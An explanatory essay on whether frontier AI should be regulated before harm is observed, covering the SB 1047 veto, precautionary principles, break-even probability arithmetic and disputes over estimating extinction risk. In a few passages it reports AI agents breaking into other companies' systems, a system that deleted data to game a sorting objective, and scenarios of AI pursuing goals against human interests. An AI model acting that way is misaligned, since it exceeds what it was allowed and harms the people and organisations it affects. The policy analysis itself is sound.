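# Precautionary replies to the demand for observed AI harm before regulating

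## The demand for observed harm and who makes it

Developers of artificial intelligence, like other software companies, have mostly been able to release a product first and answer for the damage afterwards. Drug companies, by contrast, have to satisfy regulators that a new medicine is safe and effective before they may sell it. Since about 2023, legislators in several countries have argued over whether to change the arrangement for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Those proposing changes worry about catastrophic harm, meaning mass casualties or very large economic loss, up to human extinction.

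The demand for observed harm is one answer to such proposals. On this view, legislators should delay binding AI rules until someone has observed the harm those rules target. Its critics usually draw on the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off action against a serious threat.

Members of Congress, computer scientists, a venture capitalist, free-market writers and the governor of the Bank of England have all made something like the demand, but their views differ. The strict version rules out any regulation until harm has occurred. The evidentiary version rules out costly regulation until there is strong evidence, which can be of any kind, including a laboratory result. The testing-first version calls for testing the models before legislating, but allows that legislation may follow. It matters who holds which version, because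 an argument that refutes the strict one may not refute the other two.

### The dispute over SB 1047

The demand became prominent in California in 2024, when Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write protocols against catastrophes, submit their safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to switch off models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. The bill targeted "critical harm", which covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

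No such harm had occurred, and opponents of SB 1047 used that as their argument. An industry coalition made the argument most plainly in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). It called the harms "entirely theoretical" and said nobody could point to a real case of a third party misusing a foundation model (a large model that serves many purposes) to cause mass casualties. This is the strict version of the demand for observed harm, applied to the harms for which it is most contentious.

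Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that she saw "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models and "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Her other objections did not depend on the absence of a disaster. She argued that the bill tied developers' liability to guidance that had not been written, because the standards and evaluations they would need to tell whether a model could cause critical harm did not yet exist. She also expected developers who faced liability for other people's misuse to stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and adapt.

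*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), the fullest critical survey of this camp, quotes Lofgren's sentence about mass casualties as an example of the demand. The sentence is worded as the strict version, but her letter as a whole fits the evidentiary version better, because she granted that the risks of open models might justify precaution and then argued that current evidence weighed against it.

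Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, after pressure from critics including Google, Mozilla and eight of the state's House Democrats, a group that Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) called an "eclectic mix". In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom rejected the strict version of the demand, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", though people often cite the veto as a victory for waiting. He objected that the bill picked out models by their cost and the computing power used to build them. He thought smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous, and that a law that missed them might give the public false comfort. He wanted rules that followed an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Newsom therefore belongs in the evidentiary camp, since such an analysis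 can be done before anyone is hurt.

Senator Scott Wiener's office answered that the bill did have an empirical basis and that voluntary commitments from industry are unenforceable. The two men were partly addressing different questions, because there can be good evidence that models are becoming more dangerous without good evidence that a particular cost or computing threshold separates the dangerous ones from the rest.

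### Marginal risk and the high evidentiary standard

Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers gave the most careful statement of the evidentiary version in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence for the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Weightier rules would therefore need stronger evidence. They did not define "highly committal", even though the term determines which policies must meet that standard. They favoured transparency requirements for advanced models, testing for dangerous capabilities before release, and reports of adverse events afterwards. They also expected "significantly more powerful and risky" models in the near future, so they were not dismissing AI risk.

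Their last milestone was a blueprint matching possible conditions to policy responses. Their examples of conditions included "specific model capabilities" as well as "specific demonstrated harms", so they did not require harm to come first either. The newsletter Transformer pointed out in 2024 that this closely resembles a trigger rule, or if-then commitment, which is an obligation agreed in advance that takes effect when specified evidence appears. Transformer read SB 1047 as already working this way, because the state would have required companies to adopt and follow such commitments while letting them decide the content. If so, someone can accept the evidentiary version and still support the bill, provided they think a duty to write and follow one's own plan is less than "highly committal". Casper and colleagues call the milestones too vague for anyone to know when the research community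 has met them, and they worry that opponents of regulation could use that vagueness to stall.

The evidence should be of marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Bommasani and colleagues use internet search engines as the comparison. A chatbot adds little risk by reciting a pathogen's published growth conditions, since a search would find them, but it may add a good deal if it can look at a novice's failed culture and explain the mistake.

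Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), adopted the term "marginal risk" and changed its meaning. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) described it as a new class of risk that requires "a paradigmatic shift in policy". He argued that existing law already covers computer systems and that legislators should depart from it only once they understand what AI adds. So far, he saw only research questions and hypotheticals.

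The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same facts. In late 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper, but the attackers exploited no new kind of weakness and gained no ability that ordinary attackers lacked. That is added risk compared with existing tools, possibly a lot of it, but it is much less clearly a new class of risk. A regulator who has to satisfy Casado's definition could therefore lack grounds for a new rule even if an old danger had multiplied.

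Casado's position is formally evidentiary, because thorough research could satisfy it. But his definition and his examples, which concern harms that did not materialise, bring it closer to the strict version. He has been open about his bias, and Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that a venture capitalist clearly has one and should not drive the conversation. The academics were less open. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the seventeen had industry affiliations that the article did not list. Those affiliations are a reason to check the academics' argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

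### Waiting for widespread harm

The bluntest recent statement of this demand comes from Mani Basharzad, a research associate at the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London. In *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026), published by the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market group, he argued that governments should do nothing until there is "clear evidence of widespread economic harm". He was replying to "We Must Act Now", an open letter that called for guardrails and institutions to prepare for large-scale job displacement, and whose signatories ranged from Joseph Stiglitz and Paul Krugman to Tyler Cowen.

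He had some evidence of his own. The economist John Cochrane had remarked that one sees AI everywhere except in productivity and labour statistics, which is where the letter's predictions should show up. A much-cited survey about graduate jobs recorded what employers expected over the next five years, not what they had done. The economist Valentin Boboc had argued that entry-level jobs were growing fastest at firms that adopted AI aggressively. This last point is weaker than it looks, because expanding firms tend to hire people and buy new tools at the same time. Fast hiring at these firms therefore does not show how AI affects entry-level work across the economy.

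Basharzad applies the strict version to jobs and growth. Unemployment usually builds over months, official statisticians count it, and a government that reacts late can still pay benefits and fund retraining. People who lose their jobs in the meantime suffer real harm, but society can still respond. He does not discuss engineered pandemics or loss of control over AI systems. Townhall (2026), a conservative American outlet, extended his conclusion to AI policy in general, advising readers to wait for more data and then take targeted measures. Labour statistics don't justify that extension, because they can be used to check that a slow harm has not begun but not to assess the risk of a sudden one.

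People who demand observed harm before regulation disagree about which harms have been observed, even when those harms can already be measured. Lofgren counted AI discrimination among the demonstrated problems that deserved attention ahead of catastrophe. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, then a senior adviser at a Stanford University centre on geopolitics and technology, dismissing action on AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem". If legislators are to wait for observed harm, someone must still decide how much harm is enough and whose measurements count.

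### Testing first

In August 2026, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20, the group of large economies, that many jurisdictions had no protocols for managing the development and release of frontier models (The National, 2026). A month later, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, he called for rigorous testing before and after deployment. He also wanted regulators to learn from incidents and near misses and to establish "credible points of intervention". On legislation, The National quoted him as saying that regulation "is not, in my view, the right place to start".

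Bailey expects models to behave unexpectedly and wants them tested for that reason, without waiting for a disaster. He also said that testing should not be treated as an alternative to future regulation. Sabah's *BoE'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026) reports that in a November interview he called for wider access to the most advanced models and more international testing, and said that setting limits was a job for lawmakers. In these reported remarks, he did not say what test result should lead lawmakers to act, or how testers would get into a laboratory that refuses them access if no law requires it.

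### Which replies reach which version

Advocates of precaution make three main replies. They argue that the harm may appear too late to act on or happen only once, that a lack of reported harm proves little when nobody is monitoring, and that people who demand proof of risk accept weaker evidence for claims of benefit and safety. The strength of these replies depends on the demand they are answering.

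| Version and holders | Harm too late or only once | Silence without monitoring | Unequal standards of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: NetChoice on catastrophe; Basharzad in FEE on the economy | Decisive against NetChoice if the premise holds; much weaker against Basharzad | Strong where no agency counts the harm; weaker for jobs | Strong: both treat AI's benefits as a reason to wait |
| Evidentiary: Bommasani and colleagues, Newsom, Casado, and Lofgren on balance | Misses, unless "strong evidence" comes to mean realised harm | Strong: outsiders cannot meet the standard with data that firms keep private | Strongest against Casado, who calls AI "tremendously safe" |
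| Testing-first: Bailey in The National | Applies to the delay between a bad result and a law | Partial: testers look for evidence, but only where they have access | Partial: tests probe safety claims, but someone must still decide what an unclear result means |

The reply about timing is the one most often aimed at the wrong people. Transformer argues that ideally nobody will ever have evidence of an AI catastrophe, because none will happen. NetChoice has to answer that argument, but Bommasani and colleagues can agree with it, since they would act on a dangerous capability. Against Bailey, the argument has to be about how long legislation takes. Transformer supposed that it might take another 24 months after a model crosses a danger threshold. Testing first is safe only if models don't cause their worst harm during that gap, or if legislators have prepared the law in advance.

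### Why the demand has force

Anyone who decides when to regulate will sometimes get it wrong. A false alarm is action against a risk that was not real; a missed alarm is failure to act against one that was. Let *p* be the probability that the risk is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed one. If the rule would in fact prevent the harm, acting has the lower expected cost when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when

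*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed alarm and a false alarm are equally harmful, one should act when the probability of harm exceeds 50 per cent. If a missed alarm is 99 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. Advocates of precaution rely on *M* being large. The best way to defend the demand for observed harm is to challenge the other terms and the assumption that the rule would work. Lofgren questioned that assumption by pointing to the missing standards.

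Rules are hard to repeal, which raises *F*. A statute creates an agency and compliance jobs, and established firms that have already paid to comply do not mind if newcomers must pay too. All of these groups have reasons to keep the rule even after the risk turns out to be imaginary, whereas a legislature that waits can change its mind next year. Basharzad's example is European employment protection, which governments have kept even though, in his view, it makes firms reluctant to hire. The argument is good against heavy rules but weaker against a reporting duty or a statute with an expiry date. It also rests on the assumption that the harm from waiting can be undone.

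One objection to relying on *p* is that past forecasts have failed. Casado recalls that many people thought OpenAI's language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that far stronger models have since been in use for years with, in his judgement, minimal effect on the threat landscape. He also says that deepfakes were expected to skew the 2024 US presidential election and did not. Two failures chosen by a critic don't establish a track record, which would also have to include the warnings that came true and the reassurances that proved false. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a deeper objection in their book *AI Snake Oil*, in a passage that Casper and colleagues quote. They argue that an estimate of the risk from artificial general intelligence is meaningless because there are no past data against which to calibrate it. If they are right, a confident low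 estimate is unjustified too. Their objection counts against policy based on a figure for *p*, but not against policy that responds to a model's measured capabilities.

The remaining reason for the demand is legitimacy. Fines, licences and shutdown orders are coercive, and in the liberal tradition a state owes the people it coerces reasons they can examine and could reasonably accept. An injury with a traceable cause provides such a reason, but a probability on which specialists differ by orders of magnitude does not. This may be the most principled ground for the demand, since it would hold even if the worried specialists were right. But a published test that others can repeat is also public evidence, so this ground favours the evidentiary version of the demand over the strict one.

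The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by many governments, calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on limited evidence risk making useless or damaging rules, while those who wait for better evidence leave society exposed. The severity of the dilemma depends partly on how fast evidence arrives, which law can influence. Casper and colleagues' main reply is that postponing transparency rules because evidence is limited helps keep it limited. Some of those they criticize have moved toward this view. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that policy should generate evidence as well as follow it.

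### The rules in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, the United States, the European Union and Britain differed in how far they had moved towards regulating AI without waiting for observed harm. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) reported in late September that US lawmakers had found little agreement on what to do about AI risks. The White House relied on voluntary standards and independent auditors, and *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that it also planned to press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. California had passed SB 53, a narrower law than SB 1047 that centres on transparency, in 2025. The European Union had a binding statute, the AI Act, and by early September its institutions had begun sending requests for information to dozens of AI companies, according to a personal newsletter,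 Moveable Feed's *The G20 Bets On Light‑Touch AI Rules* (2026). Britain was still at the proposal stage. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had been "enabled using AI tools", though *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) noted that other government statements that day did not confirm this. Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) reported that the government's AI Security Institute had just warned him, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to control them. Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI and proposed an international "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to settle during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quoted the journalist Tom Ough,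 who thought it reflected poorly on the prime minister that he had needed an attack and an official letter to reach this position.

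## What precaution requires and when it is justified

People who oppose waiting for observed harm often appeal to the precautionary principle, but they mean different things by it. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, says there are more than twenty definitions. Some are so mild that hardly anyone rejects them, while others would stop almost any new technology. The case for regulating AI before harm occurs needs only a mild version, together with ordinary reasoning about probabilities and consequences.

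### Weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". A government may still decline to act because the threat is minor, or because the measure costs too much or would not work. The wording also does not specify who must produce the evidence.

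In 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin and agreed on something much stronger. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened them, published the text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The signatories dropped the restriction to serious or irreversible damage, did not mention cost, and placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. They did not say how much that person must prove, and Sunstein points out in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that everything depends on this. Friends of the Earth's president told a US Senate subcommittee in 2002 that nobody should conduct a risky activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Kaivanto calls this the "super-strong" version and notes that, read literally, it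 sets a standard of proof of 100 per cent, higher than a criminal court's.

The weak version of the precautionary principle is enough to reject the strict demand for observed harm. A legislator who won't consider even a cheap measure against a catastrophe until people have died is treating uncertainty as a sufficient reason for delay, which the weak version rules out. But the weak version is compatible with the evidentiary demand. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify public disclosure of the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify regulatory controls. Bommasani and colleagues proposed much the same for AI, asking for stronger evidence before more burdensome rules.

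The legal scholar Richard Stewart, whose classification Sunstein uses, sorts versions of the principle by the kind of rule they support. Under the mildest version, uncertainty does not block regulation. Stricter versions require a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found harm, or the best available technology for limiting harm. The strictest prohibits an activity unless its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk. Sunstein adds a disclosure version, under which those who expose others to a possible risk must tell them what they know. California's SB 53, which emphasises transparency, is close to the disclosure version. A licence that developers could obtain only by proving a model harmless would be close to the prohibition, and someone can consistently support one of these measures and oppose the other.

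Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate against the risk of extinction by AI. They derive this duty from precaution, which they consider a general principle of international law, together with the human right to life. They rely partly on the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which has linked precaution to a state's duty of due diligence where there are plausible signs of risk. They acknowledge that exactly what the principle requires is unclear. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. Even if the duty exists, a state would have to work out which AI rules due diligence requires.

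### The paralysis objection

Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance. It requires regulators to restrict anything that might endanger health, safety or the environment, provided the risk meets a low threshold of scientific plausibility. But restrictions can pose such risks too, and so can doing nothing. A regulator who applied the strong version consistently could therefore not permit, restrict or ban an activity that poses such a risk.

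The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons, refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, shows how this happens. Kaivanto recounts that manufacturers replaced them with compounds that did far less damage or none to the ozone layer. Some substitutes proved toxic in animal tests, and they could cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poor countries. They also contributed to global warming. The strong version, read strictly, forbids both the old refrigerants and the new ones.

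The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a company has built a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. If the company releases the model, criminals may use it to break into hospitals' computer systems, but if a regulator blocks the release, hospitals lose a tool that could have found those flaws first. The strong version rules out both releasing the model and blocking it.

Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, assume that nature is benign, worry about whatever comes easily to mind, and neglect both probabilities and side effects. But psychology can also work against precaution. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay without good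 reason when a precaution costs money now and its benefits lie far in the future. People may also worry too little about a disaster that nobody has lived through, because it does not come easily to mind.

The paralysis objection is a good argument against any law that would require AI developers to prove the absence of risk. It does not count against the weak version of the precautionary principle, which Sunstein accepts. It is also only a weak argument against SB 1047, which did not require developers to prove their models harmless.

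### Planning for the worst case

Several writers have tried to save a more demanding principle by limiting when it applies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner starts from maximin, the rule that one should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) repeats his example of a choice between option A, which brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B, which brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B, but A might be the better choice if the chance of the bullet were one in ten million. Maximin is therefore most attractive when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921.

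Gardiner takes three conditions for using maximin from the philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities.
- The people choosing care little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The option they reject has outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, so that only credible dangers count.

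If extinction is a credible outcome of advanced AI, people could hardly accept it. People disagree about whether anyone can estimate its probability. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet, because many people care a lot about the cures and wealth that AI might bring. Gardiner's principle therefore gives little support to a ban on advanced AI. It seems to support a modest reporting duty better, because society would give up little by adopting one.

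Maximin is a poor basis for modest duties, however, because it compares worst cases and ignores how likely they are. If a catastrophe is still possible once companies have to file reports, the worst case is the same with or without the duty, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Strictly applied, it favours only measures that rule out the catastrophe, which for AI might mean never building the technology.

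In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, uses maximin to justify regulation that reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk, and he offers SB 1047 as a small step of that kind. He may be right about the bill, but maximin cannot be the reason for supporting it, because the claim that a law reduces a risk is about probabilities, which maximin ignores.

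Sunstein's own catastrophic-harm principle is looser, and supports precautions against the worst case when catastrophic outcomes are possible. *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, which sets out the same principle, warns that eliminating the worst case can cause more serious problems. In his 2024 article, Sunstein says that such a precaution may impose high risks and costs, eliminate large benefits or "miracles", or create uncertain risks of its own. A regulator who checks for all three is weighing costs against benefits while taking care not to neglect rare disasters.

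Others have turned to proportionality. The European Commission's 2000 guidance, most of which Sunstein finds sensible, calls for measures proportionate to the chosen level of protection and for examining the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. The philosopher Daniel Steel made the idea more precise in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). He requires consistency, meaning that the standard used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. Among the measures that meet this requirement, he prefers the least costly.

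Steel's test answers the paralysis objection. If an official blocks the flaw-finding model because misuse is plausible, she must also ask whether harm to undefended hospitals is equally plausible and grave. If it is, she cannot justify the block on those grounds and has to find another measure, such as giving hospitals access to the model before anyone else.

### The break-even probability

All these repairs bring back the cost of the precaution, its effectiveness or the likelihood of the harm. One can also reason about those quantities directly. Let *C* be the total cost of a rule, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, *e* the share of the risk that the rule removes, and *p* the probability of the catastrophe without the rule. Without the rule, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the expected loss falls to *p*(1 − *e*)*L*, but society also pays *C*. The rule is worth having when

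*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*,

which simplifies to *C* < *p* × *e* × *L*. The rule therefore breaks even at

*p\** = *C* / (*e* × *L*).

This is the earlier threshold, *F* / (*F* + *M*), adjusted for a rule that only partly works. A false alarm wastes *C*, so *F* equals *C*. A missed alarm loses what the rule would have saved minus its cost, so *M* equals *eL* − *C*. Adding *F* and *M* gives *eL*.

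Suppose a rule costs $10 billion and removes 10 per cent of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of one year's world output. If the catastrophe were otherwise certain, the rule would save $1 trillion on average, so it breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 1 per cent. A lighter rule that costs $0.1 billion and removes only 1 per cent of the risk breaks even at 0.1 per cent. These figures and the others in the table are illustrative.

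| Illustrative rule | Cost (*C*) | Share of risk removed (*e*) | Loss (*L*) | Break-even probability (*p\**) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial rule | $10 billion | 10% | $10 trillion | 1% |
| Light rule | $0.1 billion | 1% | $10 trillion | 0.1% |
| Costly rule that barely works | $10 billion | 0.1% | $10 trillion | 100% |
| Halt to development | $1 trillion | 50% | $10 trillion | 20% |
| The same halt, with a far larger loss | $1 trillion | 50% | $1,000 trillion | 0.2% |

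The weak version of the precautionary principle follows from this arithmetic. Whenever a rule costs less than it would save if the catastrophe were certain, its break-even probability is below 100 per cent, and there is no reason to wait for certainty. Someone who strictly demands observed harm in effect sets the threshold close to 100 per cent for every rule, however little it costs.

A break-even point of 1 per cent differs from Dick Cheney's "1 percent doctrine", under which a government treats a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe as a certainty. In the break-even calculation, a 1 per cent chance counts as 1 per cent, so an expensive measure can still fail the test. Sunstein rejects the doctrine, according to City Journal's review of his book *Worst-Case Scenarios*. Taken literally, the doctrine would seem to call for closing America's borders in case a cargo ship carried a nuclear weapon,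 and the closure might itself cause thousands of deaths by deepening global poverty.

The formula depends on an estimate of the rule's effectiveness, which may be the hardest figure to supply. Nobody has measured what share of catastrophic risk a reporting duty removes. If a $10 billion rule removes 0.1 per cent of the risk instead of 10 per cent, it breaks even only when the catastrophe is certain. Because standards are missing, as Lofgren points out, a developer who has no reliable test for dangerous capabilities may comply with a testing rule and learn very little. Effectiveness is negative if a rule adds to the risk by driving development towards less careful companies, and no value of *p* can then justify the rule.

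The cost has to include the wages of compliance staff, forgone benefits, and any countervailing risks that the effectiveness figure leaves out. The probability has to cover the same period as the cost and include only the risk that remains after the safety work companies would have done anyway. That baseline is hard to define for AI because customers want controllable systems, so companies already have a commercial reason to build them.

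### Whether anyone can estimate the risk of extinction

A regulator using the formula needs to know only whether *p* is above or below the break-even point, but may be unable to determine even that. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) extend their earlier objection to risk estimates by examining the ways a forecaster might justify a probability of human extinction.

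Most risk estimates rely on a reference class, a set of similar past cases. For example, an insurer predicts one driver's accidents from the records of other drivers. Forecasters have compared extinction by AI with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

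A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has observed a very large asteroid impact, but scientists can estimate the risk because they have recorded thousands of small ones and can model how frequency falls with size. There is no comparable model of technological progress and governance.

A forecaster's track record on ordinary predictions is not enough to justify trust in their estimates of rare risks, because it cannot reveal whether they exaggerate those risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a rival who knows them too but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Showing reliably that the rival was worse would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

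Estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in late 2022 in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, while the median among people with a strong forecasting record was 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts gave 12 per cent or more, and a quarter of the forecasters gave a figure close to zero.

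These disagreements matter only when a rule's break-even point lies between the estimates. The experts' median is eight times the forecasters', but both are high enough to justify the light rule in the table, so the two groups can agree on it. Only the experts' median justifies the substantial rule. The comparison is rough because the tournament figures are for extinction, while the table assumes a much smaller loss, which should be more likely.

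Narayanan and Kapoor do not trust either median. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A light rule with no other benefit would fail that test, because it is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 0.1 per cent. It would pass if it also helped with everyday problems such as fraud or software security.

### Tokson's reply and the use of forecasts

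Tokson replied that experts can estimate the parts of an extinction scenario even without a precedent for the whole. They would estimate the chance that someone builds an AI more capable than humans, then the chance that such a system pursues goals that conflict with human interests, and then the chance that it wipes out humanity. Multiplying the three gives the probability of extinction, provided each figure assumes the earlier steps have happened.

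Each part has some precedents. AI already outplays people at chess and Go. Tokson cites a system that was trained to sort data quickly and found that the quickest way was to delete it, and the agent break-ins of 2026 have since added to the evidence about control. For the last step, he cites the species that humans have driven extinct, at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate. He uses these extinctions only to estimate what might follow if someone built a superintelligent AI and lost control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed animal extinctions as a precedent because they don't help predict whether either will happen, so their objection largely doesn't apply to his argument.

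His method shows a forecaster's assumptions but does not give a precise answer. If each of the three chances could be anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent, their product could range from about 0.01 to 12.5 per cent. That range includes the break-even points of both the substantial and the light rule.

Tokson also cites a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave 3 per cent. The questions and time periods differed, but the gap is a reason not to base a law on either figure. Tokson is more persuasive when he points out that governments already act on rough estimates of the risks from pandemics and climate change. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that coercion is legitimate only if it is based on reasons people could reasonably accept. Tokson answers that this principle, taken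 seriously, would invalidate a large share of existing law.

Forecasts of nearer events are more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasting AI's capabilities and economic effects, because people can check the results and learn whom to trust. Someone who thinks catastrophe almost impossible and someone who puts it at 10 per cent can each say in advance how likely an AI system is to disable a power grid within three years, and how far such an event would change their minds. If it happens, both have to revise their estimates in public. But nobody can check the link between a disabled grid and extinction in the same way.

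### When the probability is unknown

If nobody can defensibly estimate the probability that AI will cause extinction, low estimates are as unfounded as high ones. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay applied this point to their own claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Their essay's answer is that the burden of evidence falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That may be a good rule for a liberal state, but it is a rule for deciding which side should yield when the risk is unknown, not evidence about how dangerous AI is.

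Treating an unknown probability as 50 per cent would be equally arbitrary. Sunstein rejects the old rule that one should treat outcomes as equally likely when one knows nothing about their odds. He also revives John Maynard Keynes's warning that people in such cases tend to assume the future will resemble the present. In Sunstein's example, someone reasons that because new technologies have not caused horrific harm before, AI will not either.

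People may know that the probability *p* lies within some range even if they can't give a precise figure. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty, and it is often enough for a decision. The rule is worth having if the whole range is above the break-even point, and not if the whole range is below it. Ignorance about *p* prevents a decision only when the break-even point falls inside the range. Lowering a rule's cost lowers its break-even point, so inexpensive rules can be justified under much more ignorance about *p* than expensive ones.

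For cases that remain open, Kaivanto borrows a method from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists use to decide when a faint signal is real. Under this method, a regulator should act when new evidence is sufficiently more likely to appear if the technology is harmful than if it is harmless. The required factor is the prior odds against harm, multiplied by the loss from a false alarm and divided by the loss from missing a real harm.

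A regulator considering the $10 billion rule might start with a 0.1 per cent probability of harm, or odds of 999 to 1 against. A false alarm costs $10 billion and a missed alarm $990 billion, so the rule is justified if the evidence is about ten times as likely when the models are dangerous as when they are harmless. A failed laboratory test would be enough if dangerous models fail it about ten times as often as harmless ones. This is a definite standard of evidence, and a regulator can meet it before anyone is hurt.

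When the evidence cannot distinguish harmful from harmless technology, or the public no longer trusts the scientists who produce that evidence, the decision depends entirely on the expected losses. Kaivanto expects polarisation, with people who fear missed alarms calling for AI to be shut down and people who fear false alarms calling for every restriction to be lifted. For cases between those extremes, he favours waiting and monitoring. US regulatory guidance in force until 2023 also allowed agencies to defer a decision while they gathered data. But delay has drawbacks too, and Sunstein notes that an agency without the information to judge a rule will usually be unable to judge the delay either.

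### Stories with very large losses

Under the formula, the break-even probability shrinks as the loss grows. In the table, a halt to AI development that costs $1 trillion breaks even at a 20 per cent risk when the loss is $10 trillion, but at only a 0.2 per cent risk when the loss is a hundred times larger. Some people count every life that extinction would prevent and treat the loss as practically infinite, which has the awkward result that almost any rule passes. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal damnation outweighs any earthly sacrifice.

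A defender of precaution can start by assigning the loss a finite value. Kaivanto points out that infinite values make trade-offs impossible, because no benefit, however large, could compensate for the slightest increase in risk. But a finite value is only a partial answer, since the loss can still be enormous.

Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic rules out more threats, provided "realistic" has a definite meaning. A defender of precaution should be able to describe how the harm would happen and point to evidence for the steps, including tests whose results could count against that account. An alien invasion could also destroy humanity, but nobody can describe a test that would make it more or less credible. Researchers can test whether an AI model helps a novice grow a pathogen or breaks out of a restricted computer.

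Large losses that regulation might cause also have to count. An opponent of regulation can say that a rule will delay the cure for the next great plague, or give the lead in AI to a reckless government that then loses control of its own systems. If neither side has better evidence, we cannot use the size of the loss to choose between them. Sunstein admits that break-even analysis fails when a technology's costs and benefits might each be anything from zero to nearly a trillion dollars or more and nobody can assign odds to either.

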